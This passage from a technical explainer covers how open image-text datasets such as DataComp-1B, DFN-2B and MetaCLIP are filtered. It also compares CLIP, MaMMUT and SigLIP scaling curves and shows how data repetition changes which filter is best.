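The number of samples seen in training always equals the size of the pool, so an entrant who keeps a tenth of the pool trains on each pair ten times. A strict filter has to improve the data enough to make up for this repetition.

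A run at the smallest scale took four hours on one A100, while the largest took 81 hours on 512 A100s. Small runs are useful for ruling out poor filters, but the filter that does best in them may not be the best at larger scales. The filter with the best ImageNet score at the other three scales reached only 3.9% at the smallest, where it left just 1.4 million pairs to train on, compared with 5.1% for a simpler filter.

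### What filtering adds

At the largest scale, the choice of filter changes L/14's ImageNet accuracy by almost seven points. The last row shows OpenAI's model on the same tasks, as tested by Fang and colleagues. Retrieval is the average score on COCO, Flickr30K and WinoGAViL, which tests how well a model matches images to a cue word by association.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
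|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| CommonPool with LAION's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% of CommonPool by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI's WIT-400M | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 54.3% | 61.7% |

The unfiltered run confirms MetaCLIP's finding that CLIP's training method doesn't need pairs selected by a CLIP model. The resulting model's ImageNet accuracy is less than one percentage point below the 73.1% of an L/14 trained for equally long on LAION-2B. OpenAI's model still had a small influence on the pool, because the team's classifier for explicit images used that model's image vectors.

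These runs also help explain why LAION's models beat OpenAI's at retrieval. Even unfiltered, CommonPool gives a retrieval score 2.6 points above OpenAI's. LAION's filter, which removes non-English captions as well as pairs with low CLIP scores, adds another 5.1 points. At the large scale, keeping only English captions and dropping very short captions and small images raised retrieval from 41.9% to 48.0%, while LAION's full filter raised it to 49.5%. Most of the benefit for retrieval therefore seems to come from these simple rules, probably the language rule in particular, since the tests are in English. OpenAI's data also consists of selected pairs, yet it seems unusually weak for retrieval.

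Gadre and colleagues also tried to balance the subjects in the data, but when they evened out the classes of detected objects at the medium scale, ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspected that balancing had repeated pairs about rare subjects many times, so that a batch could contain two copies of a pair and the loss would treat one copy's image and the other's caption as mismatched. MetaCLIP's cap avoids this problem because it only removes pairs about common subjects.

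### How ImageNet shaped DataComp-1B

DataComp-1B is the result of the best filter at the largest scale. The filter combines a CLIP-score cut with a comparison to ImageNet's images:

1. Keep pairs with an English caption of at least two words and six characters.
2. Encode the images with OpenAI's L/14 and group the vectors into 100,000 clusters of similar images.
3. Encode ImageNet's training images with the same model and find the nearest cluster for each one.
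4. Keep only the pairs whose images belong to one of those clusters.
5. From these, keep the pairs that are also in the top 30% of the whole pool by CLIP score, again according to OpenAI's L/14. The cutoff is 0.243.

A snapshot of a terrier would probably fall into a cluster near some of ImageNet's many dog photographs and pass step 4. A scanned tax form with an accurate caption might pass the CLIP-score cut, but step 4 would drop it if its cluster were not the closest one to any ImageNet photograph.

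Adding steps 1 to 4 to the CLIP-score cut raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 79.2%, which widened the lead over OpenAI's L/14 from 0.9 points to 3.7. The average over all 38 tasks rose by 1.3 points, but seven of those tasks are ImageNet and related datasets. The other 31 gained about one point on average. The extra steps therefore helped beyond ImageNet, though the gain on ImageNet was almost three times as large.

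The builders used examples from ImageNet to decide which subjects the model would see. This differs from training on the test set, because the model never receives ImageNet's labels and the team had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the pool. OpenAI used a milder form of this selection when it put WordNet's entries on its query list.

Selecting for ImageNet can also make a dataset worse for other purposes. Gadre and colleagues kept only English captions that contained the name of an ImageNet class. At the large scale, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered retrieval from 41.9% to 35.2%.

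The team found that a 400-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B also produces a better L/14 than OpenAI's, so the dataset's advantage over OpenAI's data doesn't come from its size. The list of links, the pool, the filtering code and the trained weights are all public, so anyone can repeat the procedure, apart from dead links. However, steps 2, 3 and 5 still rely on a model that OpenAI trained on private data.

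### Why a better classifier can be a worse filter

A data filtering network (DFN) takes one image-text pair at a time and determines whether to keep it, so the OpenAI model that LAION used for filtering was already a DFN. As open CLIP models improved, an obvious next step was to filter with one of them, train a better model on the filtered data, and repeat.

Fang and colleagues filtered DataComp's medium pool with a range of CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. They found that a filter's own ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter selected data as good as that selected by OpenAI's models, even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower than theirs.

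The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. The researchers started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean public collection, and replaced a growing share with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually as that share grew, but even a small share left the datasets they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

The likely reason is that CLIP's loss pulls together the image and text vectors of every training pair, including the bad ones. A model trained on photographs captioned "Click to enlarge" will tend to give such pairs higher scores. It can still tell dogs from bicycles, because the right class name only has to score higher than the others. A filter has to compare scores across unrelated pairs, so inflated scores for bad pairs affect it more.

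### What went into DFN-2B

The team's best filter is a B/32, no larger than the one LAION used. The researchers trained it in stages on these ingredients, then kept the top 15% of CommonPool:

| Ingredient | Public? |
|---|---|
| Starting weights from OpenAI's B/32 | Yes, but not the data behind them |
| HQITP-350M: 357 million pairs with captions verified by people | No |
| Training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, for fine-tuning | Yes |
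| CommonPool, the collection to be filtered | Yes, as links |

An L/14 trained on DFN-2B, the set of selected pairs, reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points more than one trained on DataComp-1B. It scored 4.1 points higher on retrieval, but only 0.6 points higher on average over the 38 tasks.

Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K probably accounts for much of the ImageNet gain. A B/16 trained on data from a version of the filter without this step scored 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for a B/16 trained on DFN-2B, but averaged slightly higher over all tasks, at 61.2% against 60.9%. Fine-tuning the filter raised retrieval from 59.7% to 61.1%, as expected, since two of the three retrieval tests come from the same collections as the fine-tuning data.

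Still, using ImageNet to train the filter has a different effect from training the final model on it. At DataComp's large scale, the researchers compared both options, again with a B/16:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without fine-tuning | 62.4% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 51.0% | 72.4% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuned filter | 67.8% | 59.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 28.4% |
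| Filter without fine-tuning, ImageNet added to the training data | 75.7% | 65.2% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 70.3% | 27.2% |

Adding ImageNet's images to the training data raises the ImageNet score most but barely helps with drawings or with ObjectNet's household photographs. The fine-tuned filter improves all six scores. It selects varied web images of ImageNet's subjects, so the model learns more than the style of ImageNet's photographs. DFN-2B is therefore a better dataset for recognising those subjects, but its ImageNet score isn't a neutral measure of quality.

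A good filter doesn't need OpenAI's weights. One trained from scratch on a smaller set of 135 million private pairs, then fine-tuned on ImageNet, selected data that gave an L/14 with 80.5%. The private pairs are harder to replace. Fang and colleagues trained another filter only on public pairs from Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock. At the large scale, its selection gave 59.1%, better than the 57.8% from filtering with OpenAI's B/32 but well short of the 67.8% from the full recipe. The public filter also wasn't fine-tuned, so the missing private data isn't the only cause of that gap.

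*Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes an outside attempt to rebuild the filter with public data. The rebuilt filter started from OpenAI's weights, was trained on Conceptual 12M instead of the private pairs, and was then fine-tuned on the same three public sets. A model trained on the data it selected scored 34.2% on ImageNet at DataComp's medium scale, compared with 37.1% in the original study, so the public data only partly reproduced the original result.

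The list of pairs in DFN-2B is public, but Nezhurina and colleagues found about 30% of its links dead and could download only 1.4 billion pairs. The Apple-led team built a larger dataset, DFN-5B, by applying its filter to CommonPool plus 30 billion other web images that it didn't identify. An H/14 trained on DFN-5B reached 84.4%, and outsiders can use its weights but can't rebuild the dataset.

### Two datasets on one training schedule

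In published scores for L/14 models trained with about 13 billion samples, DataComp-1B beats LAION-2B by 6.1 points (79.2% against 73.1%). But the two models came from different projects and used different optimiser settings.

CLIPA-v2, the low-cost method that trains mostly on small images, provides a cleaner comparison because only the dataset changed. Li and colleagues trained an H/14 on each dataset with the same schedule, ending at 336 pixels. The model scored 79.1% with LAION-2B and 81.8% with DataComp-1B, about 13% fewer errors. An L/14 trained on DataComp-1B with the same schedule scored 80.3%, beating the LAION-2B H/14 at half the training cost.

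The filtering runs on CommonPool give a similar estimate. With the same training code and pool, ViT-L/14 scored 3.7 points higher with DataComp's filter than with LAION's. This suggests that the 6.1-point gap overstates the effect of data selection.

Applying LAION's filter to CommonPool gave 75.5%, the same score as OpenAI's model with the same number of samples, so something other than the filter evidently held back the original LAION-2B model. The cause could be the crawl, the duplicates in LAION-2B or the training settings. At the large scale, though, pairs from the two crawls gave nearly equal scores under LAION's filter, 55.3% for CommonPool and 55.7% for LAION-2B.

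All these estimates are for ImageNet, which influenced the selection of data for DataComp-1B but not for LAION-2B, so the difference between the datasets is probably smaller on unrelated tasks.

### MetaCLIP at larger scale

MetaCLIP, the Meta-led reconstruction of OpenAI's query list and cap, matched DataComp-1B's ImageNet score for L/14 without using a CLIP filter or ImageNet's images. The team raised the cap from 20,000 to 170,000 matches per entry, which enlarged the dataset from 400 million to 2.5 billion English pairs. Training still used 12.8 billion samples, counting repeats, so each pair appeared about five times instead of 32. L/14's ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 79.2%, and H/14 reached 80.5%.

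In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the rest of the web. They argue that filtering with an existing CLIP model resembles distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's judgements. LAION, DataComp and DFN all depend on such a model. But the comparison is misleading, because a new model can outperform the filter that selected its data, as LAION's B/32 did. The objection is stronger when the filter's own training data is private, because outsiders then can't find out why it scores some pairs higher than others.

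The researchers made a separate list of entries for each language, using Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNet in 31. They also set a separate cap for each language, because a cap of 170,000 would hardly restrict a language with few pairs, and common subjects would dominate its data. In English, about 6% of all matches involve entries below the cap, so they set the cap in every other language to give the same share. In a test with B/32, ImageNet accuracy was 61.1% with one shared cap and 64.7% with separate caps, still below the 67.5% of an English-only model.

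According to the team's slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, the full dataset has 5 billion pairs, of which about 2 billion are in English. The main experiments compare English and worldwide data:

| Model | Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% |
| L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% |
| H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4% |
| H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% |
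| H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and other languages help each other once the model is large enough. The longer H/14 run used as many English pairs as the English-only run, plus pairs in other languages, and scored 0.9 points higher, but it took 2.3 times as much compute. With equal compute, worldwide data lowered the score by 0.9 points. The table has no English-only model trained on 29 billion samples, so the experiments don't establish that adding pairs in other languages helps more than training longer on English ones.

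For other uses, worldwide data is clearly better. With training held at 13 billion samples, it raised H/14's accuracy at recognising landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8%. On a version of ImageNet with class names in 280 languages, the longer run scored 50.2%, compared with 34.0% for an older H/14 trained on slightly more samples, drawn from all of LAION-5B.

Meta has released the lists of entries, the selection code, the training code and the weights, but not the image-text pairs. Another team could follow the recipe on its own crawl, but its dataset would differ from Meta's.

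Larger models trained on such data don't necessarily perform better. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports results for MetaCLIP models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 2 billion images. When combined with a language model to answer questions about pictures, the smallest averaged 52.3% and the largest 53.0%. MetaCLIP's much smaller H/14, which had processed more than six times as many samples during training, averaged 54.9%.

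### Newer datasets

Open data is scarcer in languages other than English. *DanQing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 100 million Chinese image-text pairs from Common Crawl pages of 2024 and 2025. Rules on safety, caption length and source reduced the initial 1.05 billion pairs to 706 million, and about two thirds of those images could still be downloaded. Further rules removed near-identical images, blurred images and captions with little content.

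In the last step, the researchers scored the remaining 178 million pairs with Chinese-CLIP, a model trained for Chinese captions. They dropped pairs with low scores, as LAION had done, but also those with very high scores, which often came from images that were mostly text. They report that this removed 25 million pairs, which would leave about 153 million, not 100 million, and they don't explain the difference.

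The DanQing paper tests its dataset by continuing to train SigLIP 2, a Google model, instead of starting from scratch. Training on DanQing raised the B/32 version's average over 12 Chinese classification tasks from 57.8% to 65.4%, while an equal number of pairs from Zero, an older Chinese dataset, raised it to 64.9%. The older TaiSu dataset gave better results than DanQing at finding Flickr30K photographs from Chinese captions. The right photograph ranked first for 60.5% of captions with TaiSu and 54.2% with DanQing. Because SigLIP 2 had already trained on Google's private data, these results can't show how well a model trained only on DanQing would perform.

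The data is open under a CC-BY 4.0 licence. Shen and colleagues list its download success rate as 100%, compared with about 60% for Zero and for Conceptual 12M, one of the public sources for rebuilding DFN's filter.

LAION's researchers and their partners have turned to video for new images. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) took 300 million still frames from online videos at moments where the scene changes. Video frames have no alt-text, so a small vision-language model wrote the captions. The team reports strong retrieval results for CLIP models trained on these frames, whose subjects and style differ from those of ordinary web images. The captioned frames are public and offer a way around the limits of alt-text, but a model trained on them depends on the accuracy of another model's descriptions, which is a stronger dependence than using a model only to filter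 data.

### Where the models stand

Nezhurina and colleagues compared models with L-size image encoders in June 2025. The COCO scores are Recall@5 for finding an image from its caption. They differ by up to about a point from those in the 2022 study by Cherti and colleagues.

| Model | Training data | What is open | Image width (pixels) | Samples seen | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
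| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | Links, weights | 224 | 34 billion | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI L/14 | WIT-400M | Weights | 224 | 12.8 billion | 75.5% | 60.0% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 2.5 billion pairs | Recipe, weights | 224 | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| DataComp L/14 | DataComp-1B | Links, weights | 224 | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| EVA-CLIP L/14 | Merged-2B | Public sources, weights | 224 | 4 billion | 79.8% | 70.7% |
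| openMaMMUT L/14 | DataComp-1B | Links, weights | 224 | 12.8 billion | 80.3% | 71.2% |
| SigLIP L/16 | WebLI | Weights | 256 | 40 billion | 80.4% | 75.3% |
| DFN L/14 | DFN-2B | Links, weights | 224 | 13 billion | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | WebLI | Weights | 256 | 40 billion | 82.4% | 76.8% |

WebLI is Google's private collection of about 10 billion pairs. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes Merged-2B as a mix of public sources. EVA-CLIP's developers, who used Merged-2B, started from encoders already trained on other data, including ImageNet. The 4 billion samples don't include that earlier training, which may be part of why Merged-2B looks unusually efficient.

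Larger models reach higher scores. The developers reported these scores themselves, except for the SigLIP 2 score, which comes from Chuang and colleagues. The bigG/14 result is from *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023).

| Model | Training data | What is open | Image width (pixels) | Samples seen | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP H/14 (2023) | 2.5 billion pairs | Recipe, weights | 224 | 13 billion | 80.5% |
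| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 (2025) | 5 billion pairs | Recipe, weights | 224 | 29 billion | 81.3% |
| CLIPA-v2 H/14 (2023) | DataComp-1B | Links, weights | 336 | 13 billion | 81.8% |
| CLIPA bigG/14 (2023) | DataComp-1B | Links, weights | 336 | 13 billion | 83.0% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M (2025) | WebLI | Weights | 256 | 40 billion | 83.2% |
| DFN H/14 (2023) | DFN-5B | Weights | 378 | 44 billion | 84.4% |

Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little in such a table. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) lists LAION's bigG/14 at 80.4%, while the model's developer reported 80.1%. Image size matters more. DFN's H/14 scored 83.4% at 224 pixels and a point higher after training on another 5 billion samples at 378 pixels.

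### What the remaining gap can be attributed to

OpenAI's L/14 is now well behind models trained on open data, so the relevant private competitor is SigLIP 2. It leads DFN's L/14 by about a point on ImageNet. But DFN's developers fine-tuned their filter on ImageNet, so openMaMMUT is a fairer comparison, and SigLIP 2 leads it by 2.0 points. DataComp-1B, which openMaMMUT was trained on, was also built using ImageNet images, but MetaCLIP reaches 79.2% without them, so the gap wouldn't be much larger without them.

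Most of SigLIP 2's two-point lead on ImageNet probably comes from changes to the training method rather than from private data. The original SigLIP also trained on 40 billion samples from WebLI, yet scored only 0.1 points more than openMaMMUT. SigLIP 2 gained a further 1.9 points with nominally the same data and number of samples, although Google may also have changed the mix of pairs it drew from WebLI.

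Google's SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each combination of image and text separately as a match or a mismatch. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained both versions on DataComp-1B, SigLIP improved with compute no faster than CLIP, so the sigmoid loss can be ruled out as the reason for any advantage Google's models have.

The evidence for an advantage from private data is stronger on COCO retrieval. The original SigLIP already leads openMaMMUT, the best open-data model in the table that used no COCO images, by 4.1 points. But SigLIP also saw three times as many samples, at a slightly higher resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Longer training can still help models of this size. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a different L/14 recipe improved almost linearly on most test sets as training length tripled to 24 billion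 samples seen.

Training on 40 billion samples, as SigLIP 2 did, would take about 29 passes through the open DataComp-1B, compared with four through the private WebLI. The size of private collections is therefore a plausible advantage in long training runs. That advantage has limits, though. Chuang and colleagues cite mixed results on English tests when Google's researchers expanded WebLI from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs.

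Overlap between the training data and the test images could also affect the comparison. Anyone can search CommonPool for copies of test images that its builders missed, but WebLI is private, so only Google can search it.

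## Checking whether a scaling result holds on another dataset

Comparisons between finished models such as SigLIP 2 and openMaMMUT mix the effects of data, method and training length. To separate them, researchers have to train several methods on several datasets with the same code and at many scales. Nezhurina and colleagues did this in 2025, mainly to compare CLIP with MaMMUT, a method that adds captioning to CLIP's training. They repeated the comparison on three datasets, so their results also show which conclusions hold across datasets.

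### Many short runs instead of a few long ones

The researchers combined five sizes of image encoder (small, medium, B, L and H) with patches of 32, 16 or 14 pixels, which gives 15 model configurations. They used up to 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. The datasets were Re-LAION, DFN-2B and DataComp-1B. Link rot had reduced the first two to 1.4 billion pairs each, about the size of DataComp-1B.

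This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2022 study by Cherti and colleagues. The longest runs went through their data only a little more than twice, so repetition hardly affects the curves. The researchers also tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run. The best CLIP runs used batches of 512 pairs at the shortest training lengths and 91,136 at the longest. The work took about 2.27 million GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as the 29 runs of 2022. The DFN runs cover a narrower range, with no model larger than L/14 and no run longer than about 300 million samples.

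MaMMUT runs its text network twice for each image-caption pair. In one pass, the network processes the whole caption and produces a vector for CLIP's contrastive loss. In the other, it predicts the caption word by word, using only the earlier words and the image. The training loss is the sum of the two losses. The extra pass multiplies the compute per sample by about 2.5 for the smallest model, S/32, but by only 1.2 for L/14. This may partly explain why CLIP does better in small runs.

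### A curve with a starting point and a floor

To each set of best results the researchers fitted

$$L(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

where $L$ is the error and $C$ the compute. They measured compute in GFLOPs (billions of floating-point operations) and counted only the forward pass, so their figures are about twice the GMAC figures given earlier. $E$ is the error floor described earlier. $B$ matters only in very small runs. A plain power law gives an infinite error at zero compute, whereas an untrained model guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%.

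For CLIP on DataComp-1B, the fitted values for ImageNet are $A$ = 57.862, $\alpha$ = 0.227 and $E$ = 0.111. The paper's table lists $B$ as 18.391, but this must be its natural logarithm, because $B$ = 18.391 would give an error of almost 3,000% at zero compute. With $B = e^{18.391}$, or about 97 million GFLOPs, the formula gives 100%.

Training an L/14 on 12.8 billion samples takes 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs. At that compute, the power-law term is 0.092 and the predicted error is 0.092 + 0.111, or 20.3%. Ten times the compute would reduce the power-law term to 0.054 and the predicted error to 16.5%, a relative reduction of about 18%. The plain power law that Cherti and colleagues fitted to LAION models predicts a 22% reduction for the same increase, even though its exponent is only half as large.

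The researchers tested the curve on large runs held out of the fit. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for models trained on DataComp-1B. For the first four rows, they fitted the curve only to runs below 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The last two rows are forecasts for runs four times as long as any in the study.

| Model | Samples seen | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 3.07 billion | 75.9% | 75.1–76.6% | 76.6% |
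| CLIP H/14 | 3.07 billion | 77.9% | 77.0–78.9% | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 3.07 billion | 77.7% | 77.1–78.3% | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 3.07 billion | 80.1% | 79.3–80.9% | 79.4% |
| CLIP L/14 | 12.8 billion | 79.6% | 78.8–80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 12.8 billion | 82.0% | 81.5–82.6% | 80.3% |

The forecast for the longer CLIP run is impressive because the measured score comes from the separate DataComp project. Most of the other predictions are also within a point of the measured scores. But the 95% intervals are too narrow. When the researchers fitted only runs below 2.5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, four of six held-out scores were above their intervals. The intervals include uncertainty in the fitted parameters, but not random variation between training runs or the possibility that the true curve has a different shape.

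The long MaMMUT run scored 1.7 points below its forecast. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the run went through DataComp-1B about nine times and the curve assumes mostly fresh pairs. But the CLIP model had just as much repetition and fell only 0.4 points short. Either repeated pairs hurt MaMMUT more, or its curve predicted too high a score. A second forecast for the same compute, from a curve fitted to the number of samples, gives some evidence that the first curve was too high. It predicted 79.9%, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%, and the measured 80.3% is within that interval. The researchers don't explain why their two methods disagree by two points.

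### What carried over between the datasets

MaMMUT overtakes CLIP on all three datasets, both on ImageNet and on COCO retrieval. The researchers place the crossover between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs. A CLIP L/14 reaches 10¹¹ GFLOPs early, after about 600 million samples, which is a twentieth of OpenAI's training length. A team that compared the two methods only in runs below the crossover would have chosen CLIP. The evidence is weakest for DFN, where the measurements stop near the crossover.

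The differences between OpenAI's private data and LAION's also held. As in the 2022 exponents, OpenAI's three vision transformers improve faster with scale than the Re-LAION models on ImageNet and more slowly on COCO retrieval. This answers the concern that heavy repetition of LAION's data had produced the pattern. The confirmation is only half independent, however, because the OpenAI results still come from the same three models, each of which saw its pairs 32 times.

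Rankings of the open datasets depend on the task. CLIP and MaMMUT both improve faster on ImageNet when trained on DataComp-1B than on Re-LAION. On COCO retrieval the two datasets are about equal, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. DFN beats both datasets on both tests, so the researchers recommend it. But DFN's builders had fine-tuned their filter on the ImageNet and COCO training sets, so DFN should look best on these two tests.

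The amount of compute at which one method overtakes the other also depends on the task. After fine-tuning on ADE20K, a test in which the model labels every pixel of a scene, MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at about 10⁹ GFLOPs, up to a hundred times less compute than in the zero-shot tests.

The fitted parameters are much less stable than the rankings. The researchers repeated the DataComp runs with a constant learning rate, which lets a single run supply results for every training length. MaMMUT again overtook CLIP between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs. But with the same data and architecture, its ImageNet exponent went from 0.233 to 0.379 and its floor from 7.6% to 19.8%. CLIP's floor under the constant rate is 12.1%, so the two curves, taken literally, have CLIP regaining the lead at around 10¹³ GFLOPs. The segmentation curves also cross back, at a lower compute. Nobody has trained models at these scales,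 and the second crossings are probably artefacts of the fit. Someone who copied only the exponents and floors could still mistake those crossings for predictions.

The constant schedule is useful if one needs only the rankings. The researchers report that it saves 98% of the compute. But the GPU-hours they list for DataComp, 1.03 million with the cosine schedule and 372,000 with the constant one, imply a saving of 64%, perhaps because the two totals cover different sets of runs.

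### The sigmoid loss on fixed data

When Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP and CLIP on the same data, SigLIP had no advantage. They write that this contradicts claims that SigLIP's loss makes it a better vision encoder. Those claims go back to *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, in which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) argued for something narrower.

With $s_{ij}$ again for the cosine similarity, and $z_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other combination, the sigmoid loss is

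$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

The scale $t$ and the bias $b$ are trainable and start at 10 and −10. The bias is needed because mismatches far outnumber matches. When similarities are near zero, a bias of −10 gives every combination a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768 for a batch of 32,768. Without the bias, the model would use its first training steps to learn that most combinations don't match. In a short test, adding the bias raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

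Each term of the sigmoid loss depends on only one image-text combination, so no chip needs the whole batch at once. The chips pass their text vectors around, and each holds only a small square block of similarities at a time, whereas OpenCLIP's method needs a strip as long as the batch. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with CLIP's loss.

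The researchers also compared the two losses on fixed data by training B/16 models with each on the English part of WebLI for 9 billion samples. The sigmoid loss did better with batches below about 32,000, and the gap shrank as the batch grew. The sigmoid loss performed best at a batch size of 32,000 pairs, while CLIP's loss performed best at 98,000, with a slightly lower result. In other tests they corrupted some of the images and captions, and the sigmoid models still did better.

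Most of this is compatible with the later result. In the 2025 study, the best CLIP runs of 300 million samples or more used batches of at least 16,384, a range where Zhai and colleagues also saw SigLIP's advantage fade. DataComp-1B is a filtered dataset, so tolerance of bad pairs should matter less there than on a raw crawl. Nezhurina and colleagues tested SigLIP on one dataset and one task, and their curve becomes uncertain at larger scales. But their result counts against using the high scores of Google's released SigLIP models as evidence for the SigLIP loss, because those models trained on 40 billion samples of private data. A team with few chips still has a good reason to choose the SigLIP loss.

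The study includes two more methods, again only on DataComp-1B and ImageNet. Like MaMMUT, CoCa combines contrastive and captioning losses, but it uses a more complicated text network and did worse for the same compute. It is unclear whether CoCa would overtake CLIP. Cap, which learns only to write captions, did worse than CLIP.

### Why the best filter depends on the amount of training

Those comparisons kept repetition low. A team with a large compute budget but a limited supply of good image-text pairs has to repeat its data more, which may change the ranking of datasets.

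In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter depended on training length in their experiments. They trained B/32 models on DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, with training lengths from 32 million to 640 million samples seen. LAION's filter keeps about a tenth of the pool. After 128 million samples, the model trained on that tenth beat one trained on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, or some 35 passes over the filtered pairs, the unfiltered pool gave the better model. Among CLIP-score cutoffs, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best at 32 million samples, but looser cutoffs did better by 640 million.

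Their explanation is that a pair teaches the model less each time it comes up. They start from the power law $y = a\,n^{b} + d$, where $y$ is the error, $n$ the number of samples seen and $d$ the floor. A more negative $b$ means more useful data. They then let $b$ shrink towards zero with each pass through the data:

$$b_k=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}\qquad y_K=a\,n_1^{\,b_1}\prod_{k=2}^{K}\left(\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}}\right)^{b_k}+d$$

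Here $n_k$ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass $k$, and $\tau$ is a half-life, the number of passes after which the data is half as useful. If a team combines $p$ equal parts of the pool, the combined $b$ is the average of the parts' $b$ values, and the half-life becomes $p$ times as long. The researchers justify the longer half-life by pointing to the contrastive loss, which compares each image with other images' captions. A pool twice the size allows four times as many comparisons, so the model being trained takes longer to exhaust them.

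Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool by T-MARS, a CLIP score computed after masking any text in the image. For ImageNet, they estimated $b$ at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than unseen data from the fourth-best tenth.

For a worked example, we assume that the second-best tenth has a $b$ of −0.17 and that each tenth has a half-life of four passes. A tenth of the pool is 12.8 million pairs. One team trains only on the best tenth, and another trains on the best two tenths, which together have an average $b$ of −0.175 and a half-life of eight passes. The table shows the error above the floor, scaled so that it equals 1 after one pass through the best tenth.

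| Samples seen | Best tenth only | Best two tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 25.6 million | 0.90 (2 passes) | 0.96 (1 pass) |
| 51.2 million | 0.83 (4 passes) | 0.86 (2 passes) |
| 102.4 million | 0.79 (8 passes) | 0.78 (4 passes) |
| 204.8 million | 0.77 (16 passes) | 0.72 (8 passes) |

The team with the stricter filter leads at first. By its ninth pass, $b$ has gone from −0.18 to −0.045, and further training helps little. The other team has worse pairs on average, but its model is still learning from them.

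The real fits are similar. For ImageNet, Goyal and colleagues predict that the top 10% is best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They made these predictions from models trained on single tenths, then checked them against models trained on the combinations. Their formula also fits the accuracy of the 2022 LAION models, including those trained on small datasets, whose accuracy is far from the original power law.

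The number of passes after which a filter stops helping probably doesn't transfer to larger pools. Goyal and colleagues expect that number to be higher for them, and don't know whether their parameters hold for a pool 100 times the size. They also tested only one batch size, 4,096. In the MetaCLIP experiments, 32 passes over 400 million balanced pairs produced a better B/32 model than eight passes over the 1.6-billion-pair pool, although balancing isn't the same as filtering by quality.

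### Do small trials predict large ones?

DataComp seems to suggest the opposite. Gadre and colleagues report that filters rank in largely the same order across their four scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). If the rankings always carried over, a team could choose a filter in a four-hour run and use it for a large model.

But DataComp's pool grows in step with its training length, so a run that keeps 30% of the pool always makes a little over three passes over the filtered data, whether it trains on 12.8 million samples or 12.8 billion. DataComp therefore tests whether a ranking of filters holds when the pool and training length grow together, while repetition, which drives the reversals in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, stays constant. Small trials are a reasonable guide to a large run with the same ratio of samples to pool, but a poor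 one if the pool can't grow any further.

A high correlation over all filters also leaves room for changes at the top, which is where the decision lies. Among the main filters that Gadre and colleagues list, a different one gives the best retrieval score at each scale:

| Scale | Best filter for retrieval | Its score | Unfiltered | LAION's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Captions that name ImageNet classes | 12.5% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
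| Medium | Images similar to ImageNet's | 25.6% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
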